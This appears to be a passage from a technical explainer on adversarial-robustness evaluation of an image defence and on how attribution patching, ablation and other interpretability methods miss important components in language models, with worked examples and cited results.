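| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, searching on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
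| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a logit-based loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a simple average during the search made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. The adversarial examples counted only if they fooled the original defence, so this shows that CrossMax had been making failures harder to find instead of preventing them. The final figures come from only 100 images and could be off by several points, but not by enough to explain a fall of 50.

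Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found a bug in the first version of the evaluation. The attack had several stages, and each one measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so some changes were up to ten times larger than the limit. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound only if every adversarial example is within the limit, and an attack that exceeds the limit can make a defence look worse than it is. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images and checked them with a separate program.

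### Standard tools and tailored attacks

As of 2025, AutoAttack, a combination of attacks, was the de facto standard for measuring the robustness of image classifiers, according to Yu and colleagues. They add that such combinations still overestimate the robustness of some advanced defences, especially those that combine several networks. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack.

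Zhang and colleagues argue that a reliable evaluation also needs an attack adapted to the particular defence. They think that developing one now seldom requires new research ideas, only persistence with known techniques until the defence breaks or every attempt has failed. They report that nearly all empirical defences other than adversarial training have turned out to be breakable. An adapted attack takes much more work than a standard tool, and its result depends on the evaluator's skill, so two defences with the same measured accuracy may have received very different amounts of scrutiny.

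Language models take discrete tokens as input, and there too a gradient-guided search can find fewer failures than human testers or gradient-free searches do.

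## Estimating what a gradient-based search has missed

In a robustness test, a second attack can reveal failures that the first one missed. The usual search for important components in a language model ranks them by attribution-patching score, then runs activation patching on those with the highest scores. This second step exposes false positives but not false negatives, which are among the low-scoring components it leaves untested.

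Suppose a model has 1,000 components, and 20 of them matter for some task. Five of the 20 act through a saturated softmax, so their scores are close to zero. The analyst patches the 50 components with the highest scores, which include the other 15 important ones, and rejects the 35 that have no effect. The 15 remaining findings are all correct, but the analyst has missed a quarter of the important components.

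The analyst could also audit the rest by patching 100 of the remaining 950 components at random. The chance that this misses all five is

(850/950) × (849/949) × (848/948) × (847/947) × (846/946) = 0.57,

so the audit has about a 43% chance of catching at least one. Raising that to 95% would take 428 patches. An audit that finds nothing is weak reassurance. Even if the search had missed 26 important components, more than it found, an audit of 100 would still come up empty about 5% of the time.

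A second search with a different method may find some of the missing components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored the components of five models on six tasks using both EAP-IG, which averages gradients over blended prompts, and relevance patching, which passes a different signal backwards in place of the gradient. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared 23% of the components that appeared in either. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

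If the analyst confirms both lists with real patches, the overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of the total number of important components. Suppose one search leads to 15 confirmed components and another to 12, with 9 in common. The first search found 9 of the second's 12, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the important components, there are 20 in total. This assumes that the two searches miss components for unrelated reasons. Two gradient-based searches may both give zero to the same saturated components, which would make the estimate too low.

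### Patching random subsets

An audit tests one component per run. Kramár and colleagues designed a diagnostic for AtP\*, their corrected version of attribution patching, that tests many at once and so covers every remaining component:

1. Set aside the components with the highest AtP\* scores for direct testing.
2. Draw a random subset of the rest, including each component with probability p.
3. Patch the whole subset in one run and record the effect on the output.
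4. Repeat with new subsets.
5. For each component, take the average effect of the subsets that contain it and subtract the average effect of those that don't.

If effects simply add up, the other components contribute the same amount to both averages, so the difference estimates the component's own effect.

In the invented example, suppose each of the five missed components has an effect of 1 and the other 945 have none. The analyst patches 100 subsets with p = 0.1, so each component is in about ten of them. For a missed component, the subsets that contain it have an average effect of 1.4, and the others have an average of 0.4. For an irrelevant component, both averages are about 0.5. The standard error of the difference is about 0.2, so the missed components stand out clearly. The audit used the same number of runs and would probably have caught none of them. (In real models, Kramár and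 colleagues used p = 0.01 or 0.03, because larger values consistently did worse.)

To get an upper bound, they test for each component whether its effect could be as large as some threshold θ. The test statistic is

t = (θ − |m₊ − m₋|) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋),

where m₊, s₊ and n₊ are the average effect, standard deviation and number of the subsets that contain the component, and m₋, s₋ and n₋ are the same for those that don't. A large t makes an effect of size θ implausible. The bound is the smallest θ that the test rules out for every component. Because the component with the weakest evidence sets the bound, there is no need for a further correction for testing many components. If the largest difference in the example is 1.3, the 95% bound is about 1.3 + 1.8 × 0.2 = 1.7. The analyst can then patch the components with the largest differences directly.

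Kramár and colleagues computed such bounds after setting aside the top 1,024 components. On a single pair of prompts, the bound fell to the size of the largest real miss reasonably early in the sampling. On a larger set of prompts, where AtP\* had missed nothing large, the bound kept falling as they added samples. The diagnostic also took much less computation on this larger set than patching the top 1,024 components on every prompt pair.

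The weak point is the assumption that effects add up. If components interact in pairs, the expected difference for component n is

I(n) + p × Σ σ(n, n′),

where I(n) is the effect of patching n alone and σ(n, n′) is the extra effect of patching n and n′ together. Suppose two heads cover for each other, so that patching either one does nothing but patching both lowers the output by 3. With p = 0.01, each head gets an estimate of −0.03. That is nearly right for a single patch, but the bound gives no warning about the pair, which appears together in only one subset in 10,000. *ProxySPEX* (2025) takes another approach and uses the results of subset runs to learn the interactions themselves.

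The test also assumes that subset effects are roughly normally distributed and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to hold, though they suggest that resampling the data might be more reliable. On a set of prompts, the bound applies to a component's average effect, so a component that responds to only one name can have an average effect well below the bound and still be essential on prompts with that name.

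*Certified Circuits* (2026) reruns a circuit search on many random subsets of a dataset and certifies which components would stay in or out of the circuit if someone added or removed a few examples. This protects against accidents of sampling, but a component whose gradient is zero on every example could still be certified as absent.

### Correcting scores with a few exact measurements

Exact patches can also improve the scores of unpatched components if the patched and unpatched components have similar errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang et al., October 2026) proposes GUIDED-AP, which relies on errors that share a sign within a prompt or recur across prompts. The errors are also concentrated in a few components, with four accounting for 80% of the total error in GPT-2.

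On a single prompt, GUIDED-AP chooses its sample by dividing a layer's units into eight equal groups by the size of their estimated effects and drawing at random from each group. It then shifts every unmeasured estimate by the sample's median error and uses the rest of its 256 patches per layer on the units with the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues use the median because a few huge errors would distort the mean.

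The table shows how much this reduced the average error, compared with spending the same running time entirely on the largest estimates.

| Model | Names | Facts | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17% | 18% | 14% |

The sample needs to be random. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the units with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on the names task in Gemma. The highest-scoring components are therefore a poor guide to the unchecked ones, and even if the top 50 of 1,000 candidates all prove correct, the search may still be badly wrong about the other 950.

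The shift makes the estimates more accurate but doesn't by itself reveal missed components, because it leaves the order of the unmeasured units unchanged. Both GUIDED-AP and the comparison method already found nearly all of the ten largest effects in Gemma, which left little room to find more of them.

The version for many prompts, which worked well on the factual task, learns a separate correction for each attention head it measures. It measures heads in order of estimated effect, largest first, until the budget runs out. On the factual task, it measured only 13% to 18% of the heads, and the rest kept their original scores. A head that always scores near zero is therefore among the least likely to be corrected.

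Zhang and colleagues also used past errors to choose which heads to patch on new prompts. They tested this with 16 patches per prompt on the names task and compared it with patching the heads that had the largest estimates, at the same projected total computation. Using past errors lowered the error by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Switching a unit on

All these methods treat the real patch as the correct answer. If a unit is off on both prompts, the real patch replaces zero with zero and has no effect, and neither does setting the unit to zero. To learn what such a unit would do, the analyst has to give it a positive activation and see how the output changes.

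A layer can have thousands of units that are off, so it helps to know which to try switching on first. We can rank them using the gradient with respect to each unit's *activation*, which is usually nonzero even when the unit is off. Multiplying this gradient by a trial activation estimates the effect of switching the unit on, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every unit that is off. Kramár and colleagues suggest a similar method for finding sparse autoencoder latents that would have a significant effect if activated.

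This ranking can also produce false negatives. If a unit is off and acts only through a later unit that is also off, the first unit's gradient is zero, even though switching it on strongly might activate the later unit. A random sample of the low-ranked units is worth testing here as well.

The result also depends on the trial value, because a large enough value can make almost any connected unit look important. For a unit that fires on other prompts, its usual activation on those prompts is a sensible choice. A dead unit has no usual activation, so the analyst has to borrow a value from other units in the layer and should try more than one.

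A high activation does not by itself mean a large influence either. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) ranked the active latents of a sparse autoencoder in two ways, by activation alone and by a score that also used the gradient of the output. On average, only 18% of the top latents in the first ranking were also among the top latents in the second.

The analyst can instead look for text that activates the unit naturally. *ContextBench* (2025) compares methods for rewriting text so that a chosen latent activates. If such a search succeeds, the analyst can study the unit on a real input, with the rest of the model responding to the same text. If it fails, a forced activation may be the only evidence available.

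### Activations that never occur naturally

A forced activation can put the model in a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that such states can activate "hidden pathways", computations that never happen with natural activations. An intervention that has no visible effect in the contexts tested can still change behaviour in others.

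To measure how easily this misleads researchers, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway began with a ReLU unit whose threshold was just above the highest input it received on any test prompt, so the units were dead on those prompts and the models' decisions did not change. By switching the pathways off, they could tell exactly which interventions depended on them.

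They then trained patching directions with distributed alignment search. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", most of the successful patches relied on the planted pathways. When these pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful patches got over half of their decision margin from the pathways. On subject–verb agreement, the share varied from 0.2% to 76%, depending on the model and the type of pathway. A method that searches for the largest effect will use a dead unit if that is the easiest way to change the answer.

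Checking whether the patched activations looked normal didn't help. On the pronoun task, patches that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than patches that worked through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen had more success when they forced later units back into the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared.

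In unmodified models, this test found few problems. When Liu and Chen copied a whole activation from another prompt, none of the successful patches relied substantially on later units outside their natural range. For the other standard interventions, at most 0.8% did. The main exception was a restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B, in which 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement relied on such units. These were normally active units pushed beyond their natural range, not dormant ones.

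But in models with planted pathways, the test caught at most 2.6% of the misleading successes in which every unit stayed within its natural range and only the combination of values was unusual, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which individual units left their ranges.

The good results for ordinary patching don't carry over to dead units. Ordinary patching copies an activation that some prompt produced, but no input in the dataset gives a dead unit a positive activation. An analyst could run Liu and Chen's test after switching the unit on, but a failure would be hard to interpret, because a rare input that does activate the unit might also push later units outside their usual ranges.

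### When removing a component changes little

Ablation, which removes components one at a time, doesn't use gradients, but it still misses a component if another takes over its role. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes the general problem as overdetermination. If several causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing any one of them changes nothing. A circuit can also reproduce the model's answers and still be incomplete. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a small set of components can account for the whole effect while leaving out redundant contributors.

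*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model causes another layer to compensate. The models were trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and might have encouraged such compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model makes up for the loss of a single attention head on ordinary text. They compared the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the change in that logit after they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3.

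Many heads in later layers showed such self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so losing the head improved the prediction. Part of the repair came from layer normalization, which rescales the remaining contributions when one shrinks. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough.

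They argue that incomplete repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it might seem. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so these still rank near the top even if ablation considerably underestimates their effect. The problem is worse on narrow tasks, where repair can be complete.

### Testing for backups

In a well-documented example, three main attention heads help GPT-2 complete a sentence with the recipient's name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate.

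Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based on those three can distinguish them. They instead remove the main heads and score each remaining head by how much its ablation effect increases. For example, if ablating a backup has an effect of 0.01 in the intact model and 0.80 after the main heads are removed, its score is 0.79. An irrelevant head scores about 0, and so does a head that is equally important in both states.

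The table shows how well several scores separate the eight backups from the other heads. Each value is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head alone | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0.665 |
| Gradient after removing the main heads | 0.767 |
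| Growth in the AtP\* estimate after removing them | 0.938 |
| Growth in the ablation effect after removing them | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states mattered far more than the choice between gradients and exact ablation. Removing the right heads also mattered. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that disturbed the output about as much, the result fell to 0.40. The method therefore can't be used if the first search missed the main components, because the analyst must already know which ones to remove.

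Patching in both directions can reveal redundant components when all of them are active. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares corrupting one component of a clean run with restoring one component of a corrupted run. Three simple functions show the difference when both inputs are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Function | Change when one input is corrupted | Change when one input is restored |
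|---|---|---|
| OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 1 |
| AND: min(x₁, x₂) | −1 | 0 |
| Sum: x₁ + x₂ | −1 | 1 |

Corrupting inputs misses the OR and restoring them misses the AND, so Chen and colleagues do both. They also explain why exact searches can do somewhat better than gradients on the OR. A search that permanently removes components one by one discards the first input, which makes the second essential, so it keeps the second. The gradient in the clean run is zero for both. Patching in either direction still misses a backup that is off in both runs, because its activation is the same in each.

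*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how models represent whether something is alive. After identifying a circuit, the researchers removed its connections and reran EAP-IG on what remained. They found no strong, compact backup circuit, but they note that a backup could be spread over many more connections or appear only with different data.
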